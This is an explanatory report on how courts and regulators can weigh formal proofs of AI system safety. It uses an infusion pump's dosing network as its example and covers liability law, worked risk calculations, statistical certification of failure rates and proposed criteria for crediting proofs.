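The committee's explanatory note is still useful to a judge assessing a verifier's output. In it, the committee recommends asking whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, and whether they can reproduce the result. The court should also consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

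The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarizes. Hearsay rules generally bar witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit. The committee considers hearsay rules a poor fit because they exist to let lawyers question the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. For a verifier, checking a certificate is a better safeguard than cross-examination would be.

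### Britain's presumption and the Post Office

From the mid-1980s, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament abolished this requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless the defendant gave them a reason to doubt it.

The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the person who ran it. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to the system, mainly of theft, fraud or false accounting. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more with a single law. In January 2025 the government asked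 for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that a computer was working properly.

The presumption was especially unfair because the defendants could not get the information they needed to challenge it. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but branch managers accused of theft could not search it, and the Post Office insisted that the system was robust.

The Horizon scandal is a reason not to presume that a verifier's verdict is correct. It is not evidence that proofs are unreliable, because Horizon was ordinary software without a formal proof. An injured patient would be in a similar position to the branch managers, because the manufacturer has the network, the verifier and the records of failed runs. A judge who hears the word "proved" might also be less willing to order their disclosure. The manufacturer should therefore have to show that the proof is sound, and the patient's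 expert should be able to check the certificate.

### Negligence and defective design

A court that admits a proof must still decide how it affects liability. In a negligence case, the question is whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. American judges sometimes express this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P · L,

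where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

Suppose extending the dosing proof from 100 kg to 130 kg would cost $30,000. If leaving out heavier patients creates a 2% chance of one serious overdose over the product's life, with a loss of $5 million, then the expected loss, P · L, is $100,000. This exceeds the cost of the extension, B, so the manufacturer should pay for it. As AI makes proofs cheaper, B falls and it becomes harder to justify not having one. A manufacturer may be liable for lacking such a proof even if its competitors lack one too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs had them.

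Many US claims concern a defective design instead, and the law varies by state. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes the two tests that Florida courts use. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under both tests, courts judge a product by the technology available when the manufacturer made it.

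*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury can apply such tests to driver assistance. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot system in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. Carrier Management (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for it. The car hit a parked vehicle, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

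McGee was pressing the accelerator, and Tesla blamed him for the crash. Before the trial, the judge held that a reasonable jury could still find Autopilot's design defective, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages.

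In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In a brief supporting Tesla, the Chamber and three other business groups argue that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the verdict punishes a company for adding a safety feature.

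According to the brief, the plaintiffs said the car should have had a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. A proof that Autopilot always keeps a safe distance from a car ahead in its lane would not have answered any of these complaints. If the proof had also assumed highway driving, the plaintiffs could have asked why the car let McGee use Autopilot on a road with an intersection. When a manufacturer's proof assumes a particular operating domain, a court has good reason to ask whether the product stays within it.

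### When regulatory approval blocks a lawsuit

Approval by a federal agency can sometimes protect a manufacturer from state-law claims, a doctrine known as pre-emption. For medical devices, this protection depends largely on how the product reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst inside a patient's artery. The FDA had granted the device premarket approval after a detailed safety review, and the Supreme Court held that a jury could not impose different requirements under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), by contrast, the court let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker that had come through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a new device is equivalent to an older one.

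A proof does not create this protection. The manufacturer of a dosing pump with 510(k) clearance could include a flawless proof in its application and still face a lawsuit like Lohr's. Premarket approval can protect a manufacturer even from claims about risks its proof doesn't cover. If the network gives a patient too little of an antibiotic, the approval may block a claim that the design was defective, even though the proof covered only overdoses. The FDA needs to examine risks outside the specification because patients may later be unable to challenge the design in court.

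*Riegel* still allows claims that a manufacturer broke the federal requirements. If the FDA approved a pump with a stated ceiling and the manufacturer sold it with a different network, a patient could argue that the product was not the one the agency had approved. A precise specification would make that easier to show.

Carmakers have less protection. Under the federal vehicle safety law, meeting a standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, though a specific federal standard can still pre-empt some claims. No federal standard covers a self-driving car's driving decisions, so a proof about those decisions gives the carmaker no such protection.

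### The new EU liability directive

EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, into national law. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive makes it easier to obtain evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a way that is easy to understand. For the pump, that could mean explaining the specification and its assumptions instead of handing over thousands of lines of proof code.

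If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or causal link may only have to show that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

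A proof could support the rebuttal by showing that the network did not command an overdose. But the manufacturer is liable for the whole pump, which is still defective if the evidence points to the motor or the sensor instead. The proof would be much more useful to a company that supplied only the network, since suppliers of defective components can also be liable.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so what the company's own engineers knew does not matter. If a publicly available verifier would have found the dangerous dose in an hour, a company that never ran one cannot claim that the defect was undiscoverable. A record of searches with several verifiers would support the defense if the defect lay in an effect unknown to science. The directive allows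 countries to exclude this defense in some circumstances, so its value will vary within the EU.

### Can a precise proof hurt its owner?

A careful proof leaves a written record of what the manufacturer did not prove. If a patient of 104 kg receives an overdose, the limit of 100 kg in the specification shows that somebody chose it. Lawyers on both sides could use the same documents:

| What the file shows | How the injured person could use it | How the manufacturer could use it |
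|---|---|---|
| The proof stops at 100 kg | The company knew about heavier patients and left them out | The company stated the limit and warned hospitals about it |
| A wider proof failed | The company had seen a counterexample and sold the product anyway | The company blocked the affected patients in software |
| A wider proof would have cost $30,000 | A cheap precaution was available | The money removed a more serious hazard |
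| The sensor must be accurate to 3 mg per liter | The company relied on an assumption it never tested | The company tested each sensor before sale |

The right-hand column helps only if the manufacturer acted on what it knew. The most damaging record is probably one showing that a proof failed and the manufacturer did nothing, because a jury may treat it as evidence of conscious disregard and award punitive damages. A company's lawyers might therefore advise engineers not to attempt proofs that could fail.

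That advice would often be shortsighted. A manufacturer of a high-risk product usually has to keep a list of hazards, so avoiding the proof would not remove the evidence that it knew about them. A vague claim of "proven safety" also creates liability under advertising law. If a proof attempt reveals a dangerous dose before the pump goes on sale, the company can correct it before anyone is hurt.

US evidence law removes part of the disincentive to improve safety after an accident. Under Federal Rule 407, an injured person can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the original design was defective. If the manufacturer extends its specification to 130 kg after an overdose, the patient's lawyer can't use the extension as an admission that the original was defective, though it may be admissible for other purposes. Documents written before the accident, when a proof could do the most good,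 have no such general protection.

### Should verified systems get a safe harbor?

A safe harbor is a rule that protects companies from some or all liability if they meet stated conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has had one that gives companies a defense to certain data-breach claims if their security program follows a recognized framework. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill that would protect AI developers who publish technical documentation from some lawsuits over professional use of their products. A legislature could offer similar protection to manufacturers that prove their systems meet a specification.

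Supporters could argue that manufacturers now have little commercial reason to pay for proofs, and that protection from lawsuits would give them one. It would also encourage them to write down their assumptions instead of hiding them. A court could check compliance more easily than under Ohio's law, because software can check a certificate but not whether a security program is reasonable. In the *Benavides* brief, business groups argue more generally that large verdicts are an "innovation tax" that may keep safer products off the market.

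Critics could reply that the manufacturer usually writes the specification, so a broad safe harbor could protect the maker of a pump that avoids overdoses by leaving infections untreated. It would also weaken the incentive to look for hazards outside the specification, where failures are most likely once the proof is sound. Injured people, who are least able to judge or prevent the risk, would bear the losses.

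Legislators could limit the protection to the hazard that the proof covers. Florida already has a similar rule for government safety standards. Its courts presume that a product is not defective if the part that allegedly caused the harm met a mandatory standard designed to prevent that type of harm, but the injured person can rebut the presumption.

But a rule this narrow would give a manufacturer with a valid proof little protection from damages. If the proof is valid and its assumptions are true, the network can't order an overdose. If a patient receives one anyway, either an assumption was false or another part of the pump failed, and the proof isn't evidence that the manufacturer handled either risk well. To protect the manufacturer, the safe harbor would have to extend to risks that the proof doesn't cover.

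The narrow rule could still save time. A patient who alleges that the network miscalculated would have to identify a flaw in the proof or a false assumption, not just cite the complexity of AI. That would be fair only if the manufacturer had disclosed the certificate, the assumptions and the pump's records. Legislators could also shield a company from punitive damages for a failed proof attempt if it reported the result promptly and acted on it. Companies would then have one less reason to avoid looking for defects, and injured people could still receive compensation.

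## How far should a proof lower an estimate of risk?

Unlike a court, a regulator often has to put a number on the weight it gives a proof. Some safety standards set limits such as one dangerous failure in a billion hours, and a manufacturer that wants to drop some tests has to show that its product still meets those limits. The regulator then has to estimate how much of the risk the proof covers and how likely it is that the proof doesn't apply to the product.

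### The limits of testing

The 3,000 tests of the infusion pump's network are an example of a general rule. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) The rule also applies to hours of operation. To support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, a thousand pumps would have to run continuously for about 340 years, or three billion hours in total, without a failure.

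Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would expect to wait more than a million years for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies on test. Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

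In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving nonstop at 25 mph. Waymo's robotaxis have now driven about that far, but they did so after entering public service.

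*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same limit for an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer must therefore first see the program run for a billion hours without a failure. An observer can claim more only by starting with strong beliefs that have some other scientific basis. A proof is one of the few things that could provide that basis, which is the best argument for proofs.

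Some engineers think even the 3/n rule justifies too much confidence, because it assumes that every run has the same chance of failing. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles February 29. If it starts on March 1, 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure. The rule then gives an upper bound of about one failure in 11,700 hours. That is correct as a long-run average, but every copy in the world will fail on the same day. A proof that covers every date would rule this fault out, and a failed attempt at the proof could reveal it before the program goes on sale. Tudor's company sells verification tools, but the example doesn't depend on that.

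### The risk that remains

A simple model shows how much a proof can contribute. Let R be the product's total risk without the proof, and c the share of R that comes from hazards the proof covers. Let d be the probability that the proof does not apply to the real product, for example because a sensor is less accurate than the proof assumes. If the proof applies, it removes the hazards it covers. If it does not, suppose that those hazards stay as they were. The remaining risk is then

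R · [(1 − c) + c · d].

Suppose an infusion pump seriously harms one patient in 100,000, so R is 10⁻⁵. Overdoses ordered by its dosing network account for 30% of that risk, and the authority thinks there is a 5% chance that the proof does not apply. The proof then lowers the estimate by 28.5%, to 10⁻⁵ · (0.7 + 0.3 · 0.05), or 7.15 × 10⁻⁶.

The table gives the remaining risk, in harms per million patients, for other values:

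| Share of risk covered | d = 0.5 | d = 0.05 | d = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.3 | 8.50 | 7.15 | 7.00 |
| c = 0.9 | 5.50 | 1.45 | 1.01 |
| c = 0.99 | 5.05 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

When the proof covers 30% of the risk, making it more certain hardly helps. Reducing the doubt about the proof from 5% to 0.1% lowers the remaining risk by only 2%. Even a perfect proof would leave 7 harms per million, so the manufacturer would do more good by improving the motor or the display. When the proof covers 99% of the risk, the same reduction in doubt lowers the remaining risk by about 80%.

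The value of c comes from hazard analysis, not from the proof, and it can be smaller than engineers expect. Daniels and Tudor report that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements. But in several accidents, software did exactly what unsafe requirements specified. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway in Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. A proof that the code met this requirement would have been valid but would not have covered the hazard.

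When the proof does not apply, the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk if the only problem is a tiny rounding error, because the network probably still behaves well. It understates the risk if the manufacturer dropped tests because of the proof. Suppose those tests would have exposed most dangerous faults, and dropping them makes the covered hazards k times as large whenever the proof does not apply. The last term then becomes c · d · k. With k = 10, the pump's remaining risk rises to 8.5 × 10⁻⁶, and with k = 20 the proof no longer lowers the risk at all. The break-even point is always k = 1/d, so a manufacturer that wants to replace tests with a proof needs a much smaller d than one that adds a proof to its tests.

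The proof can also affect the hazards it does not cover. Developers sometimes accept lower accuracy to make a network easier to verify. If the lower accuracy raised the other 70% of the pump's risk by more than about 41%, patients would be worse off than without the proof.

### A proved channel beside a tested one

A proof can lower an estimate of risk further if it concerns a simple, separate device that guards against the failures of a complicated one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) asked how to combine a measured failure rate for one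 system with a claim that the other has no faults.

If engineers had only tested both channels, they could not simply multiply the two failure rates. A situation that is difficult for one channel is often difficult for the other, so two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will usually fail together more than once in a million. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider whether the simple channel is "perfect", meaning that it would never fail critically however long it ran. If pA is the probability that the tested channel fails on a random demand, and pB is the probability that the proved channel is imperfect, then

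P(system fails) ≤ pA · pB.

The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so the system can fail only when the tested channel fails and the proved one is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that the proved channel, if imperfect, fails every time the tested one does.

Multiplying the probabilities requires an independence condition. Once pA is known, learning that the proved channel has a fault somewhere must not change the chance that the tested channel fails on the present demand. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this holds because imperfection is a fixed property of the channel, the same on every demand, so knowing about it doesn't help predict whether the present demand is difficult. The argument does not work if "perfect" merely means "has a valid proof", because the specification might be wrong, and pB has to include the chance that it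 is.

People's estimates of the two probabilities may still be linked. If the tested channel fails in a trial, an assessor may suspect that the designers of both channels misunderstood the requirements. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, say that an assessor's beliefs about the two will not be independent. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate probability C, and assume that the whole system fails if a shared fault exists:

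P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · pA · pB.

They consider 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for pA and 10⁻² for pB plausible and conservative. The result, about 2 × 10⁻⁵, is 50 times better than the tested channel alone. Making the proof a hundred times more trustworthy would only halve this figure, because C would then account for almost all of it. British assessors often refuse to accept any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, because they always have some doubt about what the channels share.

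In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because its fuel-control computers had stopped moving fuel between the tanks. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the computer that issues warnings ignored its output unless both fuel-control computers had failed, so a proof that the device worked would not have helped the crew.

The pump could have two channels as well. The neural network chooses a dose, and a small, proved program blocks any dose that would exceed the ceiling. Suppose tests support an overdose rate of at most one in 10,000 for the network, and the blocking program has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The product is one in a million. But if both use the same sensor, and it reads dangerously low once in 100,000 doses, the total is about 11 overdoses in a million doses, and the sensor causes ten of them. A second sensor would reduce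 the risk far more than a better proof. The blocking program might also stop doses that a patient needs, a different failure that requires its own evidence.

### Can anyone estimate the doubt?

Littlewood and Strigini thought that the probability of an error in a proof would be "quite difficult to assign". They also pointed out that if we learn a proof is wrong, we still don't know the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low. Littlewood and Rushby were more optimistic and called values of pB from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible, but they conceded that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities.

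The record of earlier proofs is one source of evidence. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, and we started with no opinion about it, the chance that it fails next time is 1/(n + 2), by a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods. Getting that chance down to 5% would take 18 successes, and 0.1% would take 998. The earlier products would also have to be similar to the new one, and there is no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The record so far is mixed, since researchers found 16 bugs in three distributed systems that developers had proved correct.

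An assessor can also estimate the doubt about each assumption separately and add the estimates. The probability that at least one assumption is false cannot exceed this sum, whether or not the assumptions are independent. If there are ten assumptions with a doubt of 0.5% each, d is at most 5%.

Tests of the proved component can then limit how much the remaining doubt adds to the estimate of risk. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the evidence from the proof and the tests. Bayesian statistics normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that assessors can rarely justify that much detail. They may be able to justify a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method then uses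 whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement leads to the least favorable conclusion.

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the pump's blocking program is perfect, but has no idea how often it fails if it is not. The program then passes 10,000 independent, realistic tests. A flaw that causes frequent failures would probably have shown up, and an extremely rare one does little harm. The least favorable possibility is a flaw that causes about one failure in 10,000 uses, which has a 37% chance of escaping all the tests. The expected probability of failure on the next use is then at most about

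(0.05 × 0.37 × 1/10,000) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.37) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁶.

Without the proof, an observer with no prior opinion would put the probability of failure at about 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times higher. Without the tests, the assessor would have to allow for a flaw that makes the program fail every time, and the probability would be 5%. The tests therefore lower the estimate much more than the proof does in this example, and a manufacturer that used the proof as a reason to skip all testing would lose most of the benefit.

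Supporters see this as a realistic way to reason about new technology. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the test driving a self-driving car needs to a feasible amount. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that support some confidence in advance. The useful question is then how much the test driving adds to that confidence.

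The weakness is that the answer depends heavily on the starting belief. If the assessor were 99.9% sure instead of 95%, the estimate for the blocking program would fall about fiftyfold with no new tests. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that someone who wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure after only 1,000 hours of testing must believe in the million hours from the start. The manufacturer has an interest in a small d, so it should not choose the value.

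Daniels and Tudor's objection also still applies, since a program whose counter overflows on its 65,536th run would pass all 10,000 tests. Salako and Muhammad (2026) develop the conservative method further in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They accept that independence between successive decisions is only an approximation and recommend checking how much the result depends on this assumption.

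Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car's planned maneuver. Such a monitor is hard to judge because a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. Even when a log records that the monitor made a mistake, it may not record whether the monitor braked needlessly or failed to brake. They found that conclusions from such data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. The pump's log should therefore record whether each wrong dose was too high or too low.

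### Certifying a failure rate without a proof

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators instead certify a measured failure rate. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require acceptable risk without specifying how much risk is acceptable. Under their proposal, an authority first publicly sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of input changes that the system must tolerate. The developer then tests the system with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which don't need access to the network's weights. Fixing δ in advance is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it separates the value judgment about acceptable risk from the measurement and lets anyone repeat the test against the same limit.

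RoMA starts with an image that the network classifies correctly and alters it at random many times within ε. Each time, it records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, and uses the fitted curve to calculate the probability of a failure. gRoMA repeats this for n randomly chosen images from one category, such as pictures of pedestrians, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the true average p exceeds the measured average p̂ by t or more:

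P(p − p̂ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

The system passes if p̂ + t is no greater than δ.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic emergency braking system and a δ of 10⁻⁹, borrowed from aviation. They say that developers can calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but do not give the result. Since t can be at most 10⁻⁹, a confidence level of 99% requires n = ln(100)/(2t²), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. At a million images per second, that would take about 73,000 years. The number is so large because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how rare failures are. Counting failures directly would require only 4.6 billion independent trials without a failure. For a limit of 1%, the method would need only about 23,000 images if the measured average were close to zero. It is therefore practical for moderate limits but not for the one in the example.

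The units also differ, because the aviation limit applies to an hour of operation and the test measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image could mean one misread image about every 9,000 hours.

The sampling assumptions are also hard to check at such low rates. In a normal distribution, a score with a 10⁻⁹ chance of being exceeded lies about six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 altered images would contain only one or two scores more than three standard deviations above it, so the calculation would depend on a part of the curve that nobody has observed. RoMA starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so the certificate does not cover pedestrians the network misses in the original image.

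The experiments that Levy and Perl cite support the method for failure rates much higher than the limit of 10⁻⁹. On ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of random typing errors in text, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. The second estimate was slightly too favorable, and its error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times that limit. The scores for such text often fail the check for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee does not hold when they do. The braking example is a proof of concept without measured results.

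Levy and Perl use statistics partly because they consider formal verification infeasible for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. That limit is too pessimistic, since the winning tool in the 2026 competition proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The failure rate measured for a statistical certificate no longer applies when conditions change, for example if a camera ages until its noise exceeds ε or the car moves to a region with different weather. Levy and Perl suggest a runtime monitor that detects such changes and brings the car to a safe stop, but the monitor would need separate evidence that it works.

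The certificate does not cover deliberate attacks, because random alterations represent only accidents. Suppose one alteration in a billion makes the network miss a pedestrian. A tester who tries 10,000 at random has a one in 100,000 chance of finding one, but an attacker can use the network's confidence scores to search for one. A proof that no such alteration exists within ε would cover both accidents and attacks.

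## Which criteria should a proof claim meet to earn credit?

An authority can use an estimate of the remaining risk to see how much a proof could be worth, but it still needs a rule for deciding whether a particular proof deserves credit. None of the authorities described so far has published such a rule for neural networks. The eight criteria below are a proposal, and each draws on an existing practice of at least one industry or agency.

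| Criterion | Existing practice it draws on |
|---|---|
| 1. The developer writes out the property and traces it to a named hazard | Traceable requirements in aircraft software; safety cases for infusion pumps |
| 2. The developer states which inputs the proof covers and what share of real operation they represent | The car industry's operational design domain; the intended use of a medical device |
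| 3. The proof concerns the weights, arithmetic and hardware in the product | Airbus's analysis of the code its compiler produces |
| 4. Each assumption has evidence, and a runtime monitor where it can fail in use | The DO-333 rule that developers justify every assumption; the railway "safety bag" |
| 5. An independent party can check the proof | Tool qualification in aviation; independent assessment bodies for railways |
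| 6. Someone estimates the remaining risk | Explicit risk estimation for railways |
| 7. An update cancels the credit until the developer repeats the proof | The FDA's change control plans; EASA's rule on new hardware |
| 8. Public wording says no more than the theorem | The FTC's rule on evidence for advertising; Cohn's proposal after the VIPER dispute |

### The hazard and the inputs

A developer should start from a hazard, such as "the network orders a dose that raises the patient's drug concentration above 40 mg per liter", and write the property that rules it out. Some properties are much easier to prove than others, so a developer who chooses the property first may pick one because it is easy to prove, even if it doesn't rule out the hazard. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of models for neural interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a computer, warns that a mathematically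 valid certificate can miss the property users care about. It recommends pairing certificates with deliberate attempts to make the model fail at its task. The developer should also list related hazards that the property does not rule out, such as underdosing by the pump.

The covered inputs are part of the theorem, so they are easy to state, but the developer needs records to show what share of real operation they make up. Suppose the pump's proof sets limits on five quantities, and each limit excludes 2% of patients. The proof covers 98% of patients if the same ones fall outside every limit, but only 90% if different patients fall outside each one. The developer therefore has to count the patients who meet all five limits at once.

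The share of patients a proof covers can also differ from the share of risk it covers. If 12% of patients weigh more than 100 kg but suffer 40% of the overdoses, a proof that applies only up to 100 kg covers 88% of patients but only 60% of the overdoses.

### The product and its assumptions

A developer can tie a proof to a product with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different code. The certificate, the test reports and the pump's service menu should all show the same code.

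Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a network fits on a small chip. A weight of 1.13 stored in steps of 1/64 becomes 1.125. Multiplying it by an input of 93 then gives about 104.63 instead of 105.09, a difference that could break a proof with a narrow margin. The developer then has to prove the property for the rounded network. Researchers have extended verification methods to such networks, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking software.

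Some assumptions can fail while the product is in use. Suppose the proof assumes that the pump's concentration sensor is never wrong by more than 3 mg per liter. Calibration records can support this when the pump leaves the factory, but sensors age. If the pump has two sensors and both are within the limit, their readings differ by at most 6 mg per liter. If they differ by more, at least one sensor is outside the limit, so a monitor can stop automatic dosing and call a nurse. The monitor cannot detect two sensors that drift together, so the hospital still has to recalibrate them regularly.

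A monitor in the pump cannot check some other assumptions. If a nurse enters 80 kg for a patient who weighs 104 kg, the pump cannot detect the mistake unless it receives the weight from another source, such as a scale in the bed.

### Checks, updates and advertising

An outside laboratory needs the specification and the weights, and preferably a certificate. Levy and Perl list the need for full access to the weights as a drawback of exact verification. A manufacturer may not want to hand over a valuable network, but the laboratory can sign a confidentiality agreement, as it would for other trade secrets.

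*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that researchers have made only a handful of attempts to have verifiers produce certificates, which are proofs that another program can check. Its best method shrinks these proofs by 37% to 82% on average and cuts the checking time by 30% to 88%.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes splitting a proof into two parts, one showing that a simplified network has the property and the other showing that the simplified network covers everything the original can do. The laboratory has to check both, because the first part alone does not show that the product has the property.

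Someone other than the manufacturer should estimate the remaining risk, including any harm from making the network less accurate so that a verifier could check it.

Credit should lapse automatically when the product changes, but the developer should have to redo only the affected work:

| Change | What the developer must redo |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | The proof and the independent check |
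| New chip or mathematical library | The bound on rounding errors |
| New sensor | The evidence for its accuracy, and the proof if its errors can be larger |
| New group of patients | The share of patients covered, and the evidence that the drug model fits them |

If an urgent security fix cannot wait for a new proof, the manufacturer can run the tests that the old proof had replaced.

The rule on public wording should apply to advertisements, labels and contracts as well as to the application for approval. If a company advertises more than the theorem proves, the authority could suspend the credit until the company corrects the advertisement. Such a penalty would fit the recommendations of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, whose report on AI accountability (NTIA, 2024) called for independent evaluations and for consequences when developers make unfounded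 claims.

### The nearest official checklist

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already published guidance on judging one kind of mathematical guarantee, differential privacy, which limits what published statistics can reveal about one person. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226), by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), aims to help buyers and officials assess such claims. NIST gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify a person in a database, and says the guidelines help readers evaluate the promises "made (and not made)".

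The draft by Near and Darais (2023) arranges the parts of a privacy guarantee in a pyramid. The top layer is ε, the number that limits how much one person's data can affect the result. The layers below include the algorithms, the security of the stored data and the decision to collect the data. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so an evaluator has to examine them all.

The draft also describes how to test whether a guarantee covers a real harm. The evaluator describes two situations that an attacker wants to tell apart, then checks whether the guarantee makes them hard to distinguish. In one example, a coffee stand publishes its monthly sales of pumpkin spice lattes, and someone wants to know whether a certain customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200.

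Suppose a differential privacy guarantee protects single purchases with ε = 0.1. Adding or removing one purchase changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. But a difference of 170 purchases allows a factor of e^17, or about 24 million. The theorem is true, yet it gives practically no protection to a customer who wants to hide whether they made 30 purchases or 200. A safety assessor can use the same method by describing an accident in detail and asking whether it could happen while the theorem remains true.

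Most of the eight criteria have a close relative in the draft:

| Proposed criterion | Closest advice in the NIST draft |
|---|---|
| Named hazard | Compare the guarantee with real privacy harms |
| Covered inputs | Assess separately any data released without differential privacy |
| Deployed product | Watch for rounding errors and revealing running times; use well-tested software libraries |
| Evidence for assumptions | Make sure that the people the guarantee relies on really are trustworthy |
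| Independent check | Include audits of the software in a future standard |
| Remaining risk | Add up the privacy loss from every analysis of the same data |
| Updates | Refuse new queries once the total allowed loss is used up |
| Public wording | Beware of "privacy theater", measures that claim to protect privacy but do not |

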